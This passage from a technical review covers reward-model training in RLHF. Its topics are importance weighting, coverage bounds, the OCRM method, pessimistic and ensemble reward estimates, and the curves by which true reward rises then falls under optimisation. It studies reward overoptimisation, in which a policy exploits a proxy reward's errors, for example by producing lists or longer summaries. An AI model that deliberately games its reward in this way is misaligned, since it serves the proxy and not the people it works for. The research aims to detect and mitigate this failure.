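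Ge and colleagues give the example of linear regression with $d$ features that have independent standard normal distributions in the old data. If the new distribution shifts the mean by a vector $\alpha$, the excess loss is proportional to $(d+\|\alpha\|^2)/n$. With 100 features and $\|\alpha\|^2=20$, the shift raises the excess loss by only 20%, although the KL divergence is 10 nats and the coverage coefficient $C$ is 485 million. Bradley-Terry training on fixed features is a form of logistic regression, for which the proof requires a sample of order $d^4$ or more, or roughly 100 million comparisons for 100 features. Ge and colleagues say this threshold may be too high.

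When no reward model in the class matches the true reward, weighting matters because it changes which approximation the fit selects. The earlier example fitted a straight-line reward model to a true reward of $2L-L^2$. If the reference policy's lengths now range evenly from 0 to 1.5, the best line has a slope of 0.5 and scores longer responses higher. If training then moves the policy to lengths between 1 and 1.5, weighting gives the old responses in that range a weight of 3 and the others zero, and the slope becomes −0.5. The refitted model scores shorter responses higher, which is correct in this range because the true reward peaks at $L=1$. The line is still a local approximation, so the developer has to refit it whenever the policy moves.

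Researchers disagree about how often real reward models are in this position. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are flexible enough to contain the truth approximately, while Ackermann and colleagues assume that human preferences generally lie outside the model class. Reweighting can help even when the class is very flexible. Ge and colleagues describe earlier work on kernel regression, where the function class is far richer than a fixed list of features. In that setting, the unweighted fit is optimal if the density ratios are bounded, but a fit with truncated weights does better if the ratios are unbounded and have a finite mean square.

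Reweighting cannot supply missing data. In the length example, no old response is longer than 1.5, so no weights would show how bad a response of length 2 is. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses ratios of occupancy measures to learn policies from a fixed dataset. It sets the ratio to zero wherever the dataset has no examples, which rules out unfamiliar behaviour instead of evaluating it.

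The rare-error example shows another limit of reweighting. The reward model only has to learn the reward gap between ordinary and bad responses, and only pairs with one of each give information about it. These mixed pairs all have the same weight, so reweighting doesn't change the fit. Once the policy produces only bad responses, every pair has zero weight except pairs of two bad responses. Those make up one in a million pairs and contain no information about the gap, so every reward function minimises the weighted loss, including the one that led the policy to produce bad responses.

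### How many labels are left

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, analyse what weighting costs when the weights are known exactly. The variance of the weights is the chi-squared divergence, $C-1$. For a predictor fixed in advance, a loss between 0 and 1 and $n$ labelled responses, the loss on the new distribution exceeds the weighted average loss in the sample by at most

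$$\frac{2\,w_{\max}\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a predictor chosen from a finite class $H$, $\log|H|$ is added to each logarithm. With 10,000 labels and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 0.042 for the mild shift. For the maximiser in the rare-error example, where $C$ and $w_{\max}$ are both 1,000, it gives 0.97, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

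The dependence on $C$ is unavoidable in general. Cortes and colleagues prove that if the class contains a predictor that is always wrong and $n$ is large enough, then with a fixed positive probability the weighted loss of at least one predictor is off by at least $\sqrt{(C-1)/(4n)}$.

If the weights have no maximum but $C$ is finite, convergence can still be guaranteed, at the slower rate of $n^{-3/8}$. But $C$ can be infinite, as it is for two normal distributions when the new standard deviation is at least $\sqrt2$ times the old one. In a simulated classification task, importance weighting learned quickly when the old data were 0.75 times as spread out as the new, but when they were only 0.3 times as spread out, its error rate was still near 50% after 5,000 examples.

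The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of labels. It is the number of responses from the new policy that would estimate an average as precisely as the $n$ weighted ones do. For a quantity $h$ with mean $\mu$ under the new policy, the variance of the weighted estimate is approximately

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w^2(h-\mu)^2\big]=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[w\,(h-\mu)^2\big]\approx\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(h).$$

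The last step assumes that $w$ and $(h-\mu)^2$ are uncorrelated under the new policy. With $m$ fresh responses, the variance would be $\mathrm{Var}_\pi(h)/m$, so the effective sample size is $n/C$.

In the mild shift, 10,000 labels on single responses are worth 3,600. The mean squared weight for comparisons is $C^2$, so 10,000 comparisons are worth only about 1,300. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, $C$ is at least 22,000 because $C\ge e^K$, so 100,000 single-response labels are worth fewer than five. The mean squared weight for comparisons is then at least 485 million, so 100,000 comparisons are worth far less than one, and one or two of them would typically carry most of the weight in the refit.

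A developer can estimate the effective sample size from the weights alone, as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, but the estimate can mislead. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that it never falls below 1, even when the weighted average has infinite variance. It also doesn't depend on the quantity the developer wants to estimate, although the same weights can work well for one quantity and very badly for another.

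The estimate $n/C$ can be too pessimistic, because very rare responses with enormous weights can dominate $C$ while having little effect on the result. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that roughly $e^K$ samples are needed if the logarithm of the density ratio does not vary much around its mean. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that this threshold still applies when $C$ is infinite.

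The earlier policy, which chooses a one-in-a-billion behaviour 1% of the time, has a $C$ of 100,000, so 100,000 labels have an effective size of 1. The labels almost certainly miss that behaviour, but the weighted estimate is accurate for the other 99% of responses. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.01. If the loss can be 1,000 on the rare behaviour, the estimate can be off by 10. The bound in Chatterjee and Diaconis is larger in the second case because it is proportional to the root mean square of the loss under the new policy.

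Even the more generous threshold requires a lot of preference data. The KL divergence between pairs is twice the divergence $K$ between single responses, so a developer needs about $e^{2K}$ comparisons. At 10 nats, that is again 485 million. A dataset of 278,496 comparisons, the size Ackermann and colleagues used, would meet the threshold only up to about 6.3 nats.

### Accepting bias to reduce variance

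Developers can make the weights less extreme. Flattening raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Relative weighting replaces $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with

$$\frac{\pi}{\alpha\,\pi_{\text{ref}}+(1-\alpha)\,\pi},$$

which can never exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. Both reduce the variance, but the weighted data no longer represent the new policy. The table applies them to single-response labels in the mild shift, where the correct share of B is 50%.

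| Weights | Share of B in the weighted data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\eta=0$) | 10% | 100% of $n$ |
| Flattened, $\eta=0.001$ | 10.02% | Almost 100% |
| Flattened, $\eta=0.5$ | 25% | 80% |
| Relative, $\alpha=0.9$ | 41% | 49% |
| Full ($\eta=1$) | 50% | 36% |

Flattening fits the reward model to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\eta}\,\pi^{\eta}$, which lies between the old and new policies. More data reduce the variance of this fit but not its bias. *Advances in Importance Sampling* warns that a high effective sample size does not show that the weighting works. The second row is an extreme case, where the effective sample size is close to the total number of labels because the weights have corrected almost nothing.

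Cortes and colleagues give a bound for any choice of weights $u$. One term is the bias, $|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(w-u)\ell]|$, and the other grows with the mean square of the weighted loss. They tested two compromises on the simulated task in which the old data were 0.75 times as spread out. Sorting the examples by weight, grouping them and using each group's average weight made learning faster than using the full weights did. Capping the largest weights made no difference until the cap affected the top 1%, and then it made the results worse. The examples with large weights may be the ones that matter most for the new distribution.

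### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weighting to RLHF in a method called Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). In theory, the developer should refit the reward model after every policy update. Since that would cost too much, OCRM works in stages:

1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons, with equal weights in the first stage.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 sampled responses.
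3. Compute new weights for the original comparisons from the current policy, and refit the reward model with them.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset the optimiser and the value function (a network that predicts the reward to come), and train again.

The method comes with an error bound for the refitted reward model. Let $\tilde\theta$ be its parameters and $\theta^*$ the best parameters in the class for the current policy. For $N$ comparisons with weights of at most $W$ and losses of at most $\ell_{\max}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

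$$\mathcal L_\pi(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal L_\pi(\theta^*)\le 4W\,\mathfrak R_N+W\,\ell_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\mathfrak R_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the class can fit random noise. The bound shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, so the refitted model approaches the best available one. But $W$ is a maximum over pairs, and so it can be as large as the square of the largest density ratio. With 278,496 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the last term alone exceeds $\ell_{\max}$ once $W$ passes 194, which can happen as soon as the policy makes some response 14 times as likely.

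The method worked with full weights in a small demonstration. The policy chooses a point in a plane, and the true reward has many peaks. The reward model is a network with only four hidden units, too simple to represent the true reward. Under ordinary training, true reward rose at first and then fell as the reward model lost accuracy. Refitting the reward model with weights made it accurate near the current policy again, and the policy was close to optimal after three stages.

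In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the gold reward model, to label the comparisons and to judge the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that this model scored higher than the dataset's reference answers. Ordinary training used PPO, except for the largest model, where it used the related algorithm GRPO.

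| Task | Language model | Ordinary training | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summarisation | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summarisation | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summarisation | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

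The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations between 1.7 and 2.9 points, and each of the other rows reports a single run. The gains on summarisation are much larger than that variation, while those on the chatbot task are small. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summarisation rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Refitting twice increased the computing time for a full run only modestly, from 549 to 653 minutes.

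### Where the gain comes from

The method improves the policy, but importance weighting probably explains little of the improvement. In all the main language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to the power $\eta=0.001$. Flattening alone gives a comparison with a log ratio of 50, about $5\times10^{21}$ times as likely under the new policy, a weight of $e^{0.05}$, or 1.05. They also used relative weighting with $\alpha=0.9$, which limits the ratio to 10 before flattening and the final weight to $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002. A log ratio of −50 gives a weight of 0.95. The refitted reward models were therefore trained on almost the same data as the first one, and the error bound, which assumes full weights, does not apply to them.

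The chatbot responses have 106 tokens, so taking the geometric mean of the tokens' density ratios would require an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that their exponent roughly takes this mean, but it is about a ninth as large.

If the weights were responsible for the gain, their strength should affect the win rate, but the win rate shows no trend across the exponents tested. In single runs with two stages, it was 74.3% for an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% for 0.003, 74.3% for 0.01 and 72.2% for 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. Over this range of exponents, the weight of a comparison with a log ratio of 50 rises from 1.05 to 4.5.

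Moving the reference for the KL penalty accounts for much of the gain. In a single-seed test on summarisation with Pythia 1B, PPO reached 59.6%, and resetting the value function and the optimiser brought this to 60.0%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the first reward model gave 67.5%, and the full method with three stages gave 71.7%. About two thirds of the 12-point gain appeared without any change to the reward model. A moving reference lets the policy move further in total, but Ackermann and colleagues could not match the full method by weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO, at any strength they tried. They note that ProRL, a training method developed concurrently, resets the reference in the same way.

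The remaining 4.2 points may come from the weights or from using a new reward model. A second model fitted to the same comparisons with equal weights could make somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes would lose some of its advantage. None of the experiments tests this, because the run with the moving reference keeps the original reward model. A run that refits the reward model at each stage with $\eta=0$ would distinguish between the two explanations.

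The timing of the refits does not support the weighting explanation either. Frequent refits should keep the reward model closer to the current policy, but refitting after every 100,000 responses worked better than refitting more often. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because the value function starts afresh at each stage and is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 responses.

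## Can assumptions about the reward function replace coverage?

A density-ratio bound does not limit the learned reward's error on responses that the reference policy never produces, and reweighting cannot supply the missing data. But reward models are not arbitrary functions, and if quality depends on a few features in a simple way, data about one group of responses also limit the learned reward's error on others. The guarantee then depends partly on an assumption about the true reward that the reference data may not be enough to confirm.

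### Linear rewards

The simplest assumption is that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r^*(x,y)=\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$. For a language model, $\phi$ is usually the list of numbers that the network computes just before its output layer. Let $\hat\theta$ be the learned weights and $\bar\phi_\pi$ the average feature vector of a policy's responses. Then

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar\phi_\pi\cdot(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\;\le\;\|\bar\phi_\pi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\;\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma},\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\phi\phi^\top],$$

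where $\|v\|_A$ means $\sqrt{v^\top A v}$. The last factor is the reward error $\varepsilon$, because $\Sigma$ averages over reference responses. The first factor measures the new policy's average features against the reference data. It takes the place of $\sqrt C$ and is never larger. To see this, note that $\bar\phi_\pi\cdot v=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,\phi\cdot v]\le\sqrt C\,\|v\|_\Sigma$ for any $v$, and set $v=\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi_\pi$.

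Suppose the only feature is length, and reference answers are spread evenly from 0 to 300 words. The true reward falls by 0.0005 per word, but the learned reward rises by 0.0005 per word, a slope error of 0.001. At 150 words, the learned reward is only 0.15 too high. The root mean square length is 173 words, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.173. If the optimised policy writes 2,000-word answers, the first factor is 2,000/173 = 11.5 and the bound is 2. The learned reward is then 1 and the true reward is −1, so the bound equals the actual error. The coverage coefficient is infinite, so $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ gives no finite bound.

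More data about short answers would fix the problem. With about 270 comparisons between random pairs of reference answers, the slope has a standard error of 0.001. With about 107,000, the standard error at 2,000 words falls to 0.1, even though none includes an answer longer than 300 words.

The linear bound fails when the policy writes lists but no reference answer contains one. The data then don't determine the weight on lists, and the first factor is infinite. The bound can also fail without warning if the true reward is not linear in the features, as in the earlier straight-line example.

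### Learning the weights from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out how many comparisons the linear case needs. Raters' choices depend on differences in reward, so the relevant matrix $\Sigma_D$ averages the products of feature differences between the two responses in each pair. If $\Sigma_D$ is invertible, the maximum-likelihood weights from $n$ comparisons satisfy, up to a constant and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

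$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D}\;\lesssim\;\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{g}+e^{-g}},$$

where $g$ is the largest possible reward gap. The factor $1/\gamma$ is the slope from the earlier table of reward gaps. The proof compares two properties of the training loss. Its curvature is at least $\gamma$ in every direction, as measured by $\Sigma_D$, and the randomness in raters' choices tilts it at the true weights by only about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The minimum therefore cannot lie far from the true weights. The number of possible responses does not appear in the bound, only the number of features.

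Even when the error is small in this sense, a policy that picks the top-scoring response can perform badly. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has four responses and two features that matter. Raters compare A with B in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, and B with C in the remaining one. B's reward is 1 lower than C's, but B still wins that comparison 27% of the time. The table shows the result when B wins, for $n=10{,}000$ and an accurate estimate of the second weight. Zhu and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector, which keeps the first weight from becoming infinite.

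| Response | Features | Comparisons | True reward | Learned reward | Learned reward minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 9,999 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −3.5 |
| B | (1, 0) | 10,000 | −1 | 1.36 | −3.6 |
| C | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The greedy policy picks A and loses 1 in true reward. Its expected regret is therefore at least 0.27, however large $n$ is, because every additional comparison is between A and B and gives no information about the first feature. This is consistent with Ge and colleagues' result that the maximum-likelihood fit predicts about as well as any method. Their new distribution is fixed in advance and their sample is large enough to determine every weight, whereas a greedy policy moves towards whatever the fit overrates.

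The remedy of Zhu and colleagues is pessimistic maximum likelihood. It takes every weight vector within the error bound of $\hat\theta$ and chooses the policy whose worst-case reward over that set is highest. With $f$ for the size of the error bound, the policy maximises

$$\hat\theta\cdot(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\|\bar\phi_\pi-v\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}.$$

Here the baseline $v$ is the feature vector of some typical response, which in the example is C. The last column of the table uses two standard errors in place of $f$, and D ranks first.

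With high probability the true weights are in the set, so the pessimistic estimate does not overrate any policy. This leaves only the underrating of the comparison policy from the three-part split, so the regret is at most $2f\,\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}$. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor when rewards are bounded.

D appears in none of the comparisons. The linear method can still choose it because D differs from C in the same feature that separates A from B. The chi-squared penalty described earlier is also pessimistic, but it would exclude D if the reference policy never produced it.

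### When the network must learn the features

Zhu and colleagues keep the features fixed, although developers usually train them along with the output layer. When the reward function is nonlinear in its parameters, their error bound has an extra term that depends on the function's curvature and does not shrink with more data. They leave removing this term as an open problem.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a network that has to learn the relevant feature itself. Each input is a vector of $d$ independent normal variables, and the true reward is a polynomial of one hidden combination of them, $u$. The polynomial has a maximum but may have several peaks. The training data are noisy reward scores instead of comparisons. A two-layer network first learns the hidden direction, then keeps its first layer fixed and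 fits its output weights.

Both stages weight an example with score $y$ by $e^{y/\beta}$ to imitate the shift that a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ produces. Higuchi and colleagues call $\beta$ the temperature and let it differ between stages.

The weighting can make a hidden direction much easier to find. For example, the true reward $-u^4+6u^2-3$, which peaks at $u=\pm\sqrt3$, has zero correlation with $u$, $u^2$ and $u^3$, so a network that learns from plain correlations needs on the order of $d^3$ examples. The weighted signal is $y\,e^{y/\beta_1}=y+y^2/\beta_1+\dots$, and the squared reward correlates with $u^2$, so the network then needs on the order of $d$ examples. For $d=1{,}000$, this reduces the number of examples from a billion to a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms.

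The useful term is divided by the temperature $\beta_1$, so it becomes small if the temperature is too high. If the temperature is too low, a few high-scoring examples dominate before the network has learned the direction. Higuchi and colleagues prove that any fixed temperature above a threshold works, and that the threshold does not increase with $d$.

The second temperature, $\beta_2$, determines how strongly the final policy favours high learned reward. To bound the loss, consider the intermediate policies $\pi_t$ that maximise $r^*+t(\hat r-r^*)$ under a KL penalty of strength $\beta_2$, as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Their true reward changes at the rate

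$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r^*]=\frac{1}{\beta_2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r^*,\,\hat r-r^*).$$

Errors on all the intermediate policies therefore matter. A Cauchy-Schwarz step converts them into the error on the weighted training data, multiplied by a root mean square density ratio between those policies and that data. Coverage has thus returned, even though the true reward depends on only one direction. (To keep the terms finite, Higuchi and colleagues also confine the policy to a bounded region.)

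Under their bounds, halving $\beta_2$ requires about 45 times as many examples to keep the sampling term the same, if the density-ratio factor stays constant and the reward has ordinary quadratic peaks, as in the example. This assumes weights based on the observed scores. Weights from an earlier, frozen reward model are closer to practice, but that model's errors can concentrate the training on a small region. The general bound then gets worse as the network uses more directions, and for ten directions the factor of 45 becomes about 16,000. These are upper bounds, so the number of examples actually needed may be much lower.

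### Ensembles as an estimate of uncertainty

For a large network, nobody can compute the set of reward functions consistent with the data. An ensemble replaces this set with a handful of separately trained reward models. Where the members disagree, the data have presumably left the reward uncertain, so the developer lowers the score:

$$\hat r_{\text{pen}}(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\hat r_k(x,y)-c\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\hat r_k(x,y)\big],$$

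where $K$ is the number of members and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Two alternatives are to subtract the standard deviation or to use the lowest member's score. In the linear case, if the members' weights were spread across the pessimistic set in proportion to its width in each direction, their standard deviation on a response would be proportional to the penalty of Zhu and colleagues.

In practice, ensemble members usually share their training data and differ only in the random seed. Linear reward models trained this way would all reach the same weights, and every member would rank A first in the four-response example. Neural networks reach different solutions, but how much they differ depends on the training procedure as well as the data.

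Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five small reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preference labels and stood in for true reward. In some runs they reversed a random 25% of the labels. With best-of-N up to N = 12,500, true reward did not fall when they used the ensemble's lowest score or subtracted a variance penalty from its average score. It did fall when they used the plain average with noisy labels. The ensembles improved final true reward over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and by about 75% with noisy ones.

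Under PPO, both cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also held back improvement. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy optimised their plain average, but by only 20% under the variance penalty. The variance penalty evidently kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed.

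### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five copies of T5, an open language model, from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models had almost identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining were each used to select the best of 16 responses in the summarisation and dialogue tasks, they selected different responses more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to score each other's selections too highly, so varying only the fine-tuning seed gives too little diversity.

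In a summarisation test, best-of-N selection used either a single reward model or an ensemble of them. At the largest ensemble-member size, summaries chosen by an ensemble with varied pretraining won 90% of comparisons against the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with varied fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons. Under reinforcement learning, a language model not trained on those data detected more overoptimisation than this judge did, which suggests that the judge shared some of the ensemble members' errors.

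Even the most diverse ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of all answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much of the source text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers.

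Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles extrapolate. Members' scores tend to differ near the boundary between good and bad responses, but far from the data the members may all extend the same trend. In the length example, suppose five members overestimate the slope by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. At 2,000 words, their average score is 2 too high, but the standard deviation is only 0.4. Subtracting one standard deviation removes a fifth of the error.

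Adding members to the ensemble would not help. Each member's reward can be written as $r^*+b+e_k$, where $b$ is the shared error and the $e_k$ are independent errors that average zero. As the ensemble grows, averaging removes the $e_k$ but leaves $b$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that under a KL penalty the policy trained on the ensemble approaches the ideal one if the members' errors are unbiased, but that shared errors persist. They also show that the loss from a given error can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens, so a modest bias is enough to change behaviour. For example, if lists are otherwise no better or worse than other answers, over-rating them by 2.4 times the penalty strength $\beta$ raises their share from 8% to 50%.

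Later methods mainly reduced the computation needed to estimate uncertainty. Some train small add-on modules instead of full copies of the network, and others average the ensemble members' weights into one model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single trained reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this method, like that of Zhu and colleagues, accounts for the limited number of comparisons but not for flaws in the pretrained features. Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, instead trains one reward model across several preference datasets so that it will work on new ones.

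### Does learned structure carry over to new preferences?

A reward model that has learned general features of good answers should stay accurate on preference data from other sources. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained reward models on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others in the same category, with no further training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B ranked correctly after training on the original labels of each helpfulness dataset.

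| Training data | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 | 67.8 | 71.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 | 79.3 | 73.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7 | 71.3 | 77.3 |

Much of the structure carries over, since accuracy stays above the 50% that guessing would score, but the amount varies greatly. The model trained on HelpSteer3 has the highest accuracy on its own test set (79.3%) and the lowest on Anthropic Helpful. There, its advantage over guessing is only about half that of a model trained on Anthropic Helpful. A developer could not have predicted this from the 79.3% alone.

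The study was mainly designed to test weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one, to imitate people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. On unfamiliar datasets, the larger models were on average 6.4 points less accurate than models trained on those datasets' own labels. When the larger models learned from their training dataset's original labels instead of the small model's, the gap was still 5.2 points, so the small model's mistakes accounted for only about 1.2 points of it.

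Le and colleagues also tried to preserve the features from pretraining. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises the reward model if its internal representation of a response moves far from the one in a frozen copy of the original network. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3 with weak labels, ANCHOR raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. They then fitted a linear reward to the frozen features of each trained model, using the original HelpSteer3 labels. This linear reward was 4.9 points more accurate on Anthropic Helpful with ANCHOR's features than with those from ordinary weak-to-strong training.

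Preserving features did not always work. Qwen3-8B trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% scored by the small model that had labelled its data. Training on the original labels gave 58.4%, which was also below the small model's score.

The datasets differ in several ways, so the study cannot isolate the cause of these failures. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and people labelled both of those datasets, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect real disagreement about what makes an answer good. Such disagreement would raise the λ term in the domain adaptation bound, and no choice of features could remove it. Most of the tests also used existing pairs of answers. ANCHOR beat ordinary weak-to-strong training by 2.2 points in the one test of selection, which involved choosing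 the best of four answers on UltraFeedback, but this test applied far less optimisation pressure than the best-of-12,500 runs of Coste and colleagues.

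## What happens to true reward in experiments as optimisation proceeds?

Experiments measure how much the learned reward overrates a policy in practice, while the bounds only limit how much it could. In an early experiment, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers optimised policies to different degrees against a reward model for summaries, then asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

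Measuring such a curve precisely takes a very large number of human comparisons, so most later experiments use a gold reward model in place of true reward.

### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty. True reward here is the gold model's score, which is given in standard deviations and starts at zero.

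They found simple formulas for the curves in terms of $d=\sqrt K$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and reward models. Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$ |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
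| True reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Best-of-N loses its whole gain in true reward at twice the peak's distance, or four times its KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses it at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the peak's KL divergence. For example, with $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.16$, true reward under best-of-N peaks at 1 standard deviation when $d=2.5$, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws. The gain would be completely lost at 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws.

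Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to N = 60,000, or 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it cannot be right when $d$ is very small.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher learned reward of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000 the answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

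Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike the training data, where the relation between learned and true reward weakens. Independent, normally distributed noise in the learned reward would not explain the fall because, as explained earlier, it would only slow the rise in true reward.

### What moves the peak

True reward peaked higher with larger reward models. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a given size. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same $\alpha$ for every size and vary only $\beta$.

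More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, barely below the 0.693 expected from guessing, whereas 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started at a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. The difference between learned and true reward was also nearly the same.

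Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach the same true reward and to overoptimise. We therefore cannot use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Some changes to a policy may increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true reward.

A developer without a gold model would like to predict the peak in true reward from the reward model's test results. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to optimisation, but *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) later found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, PPO produced similarly good policies with all reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5. Results dropped significantly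 when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy's, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO, and neither mismatch can be detected from the reward model's benchmark score alone.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods such as DPO have no separate reward model for the policy to query on new responses, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

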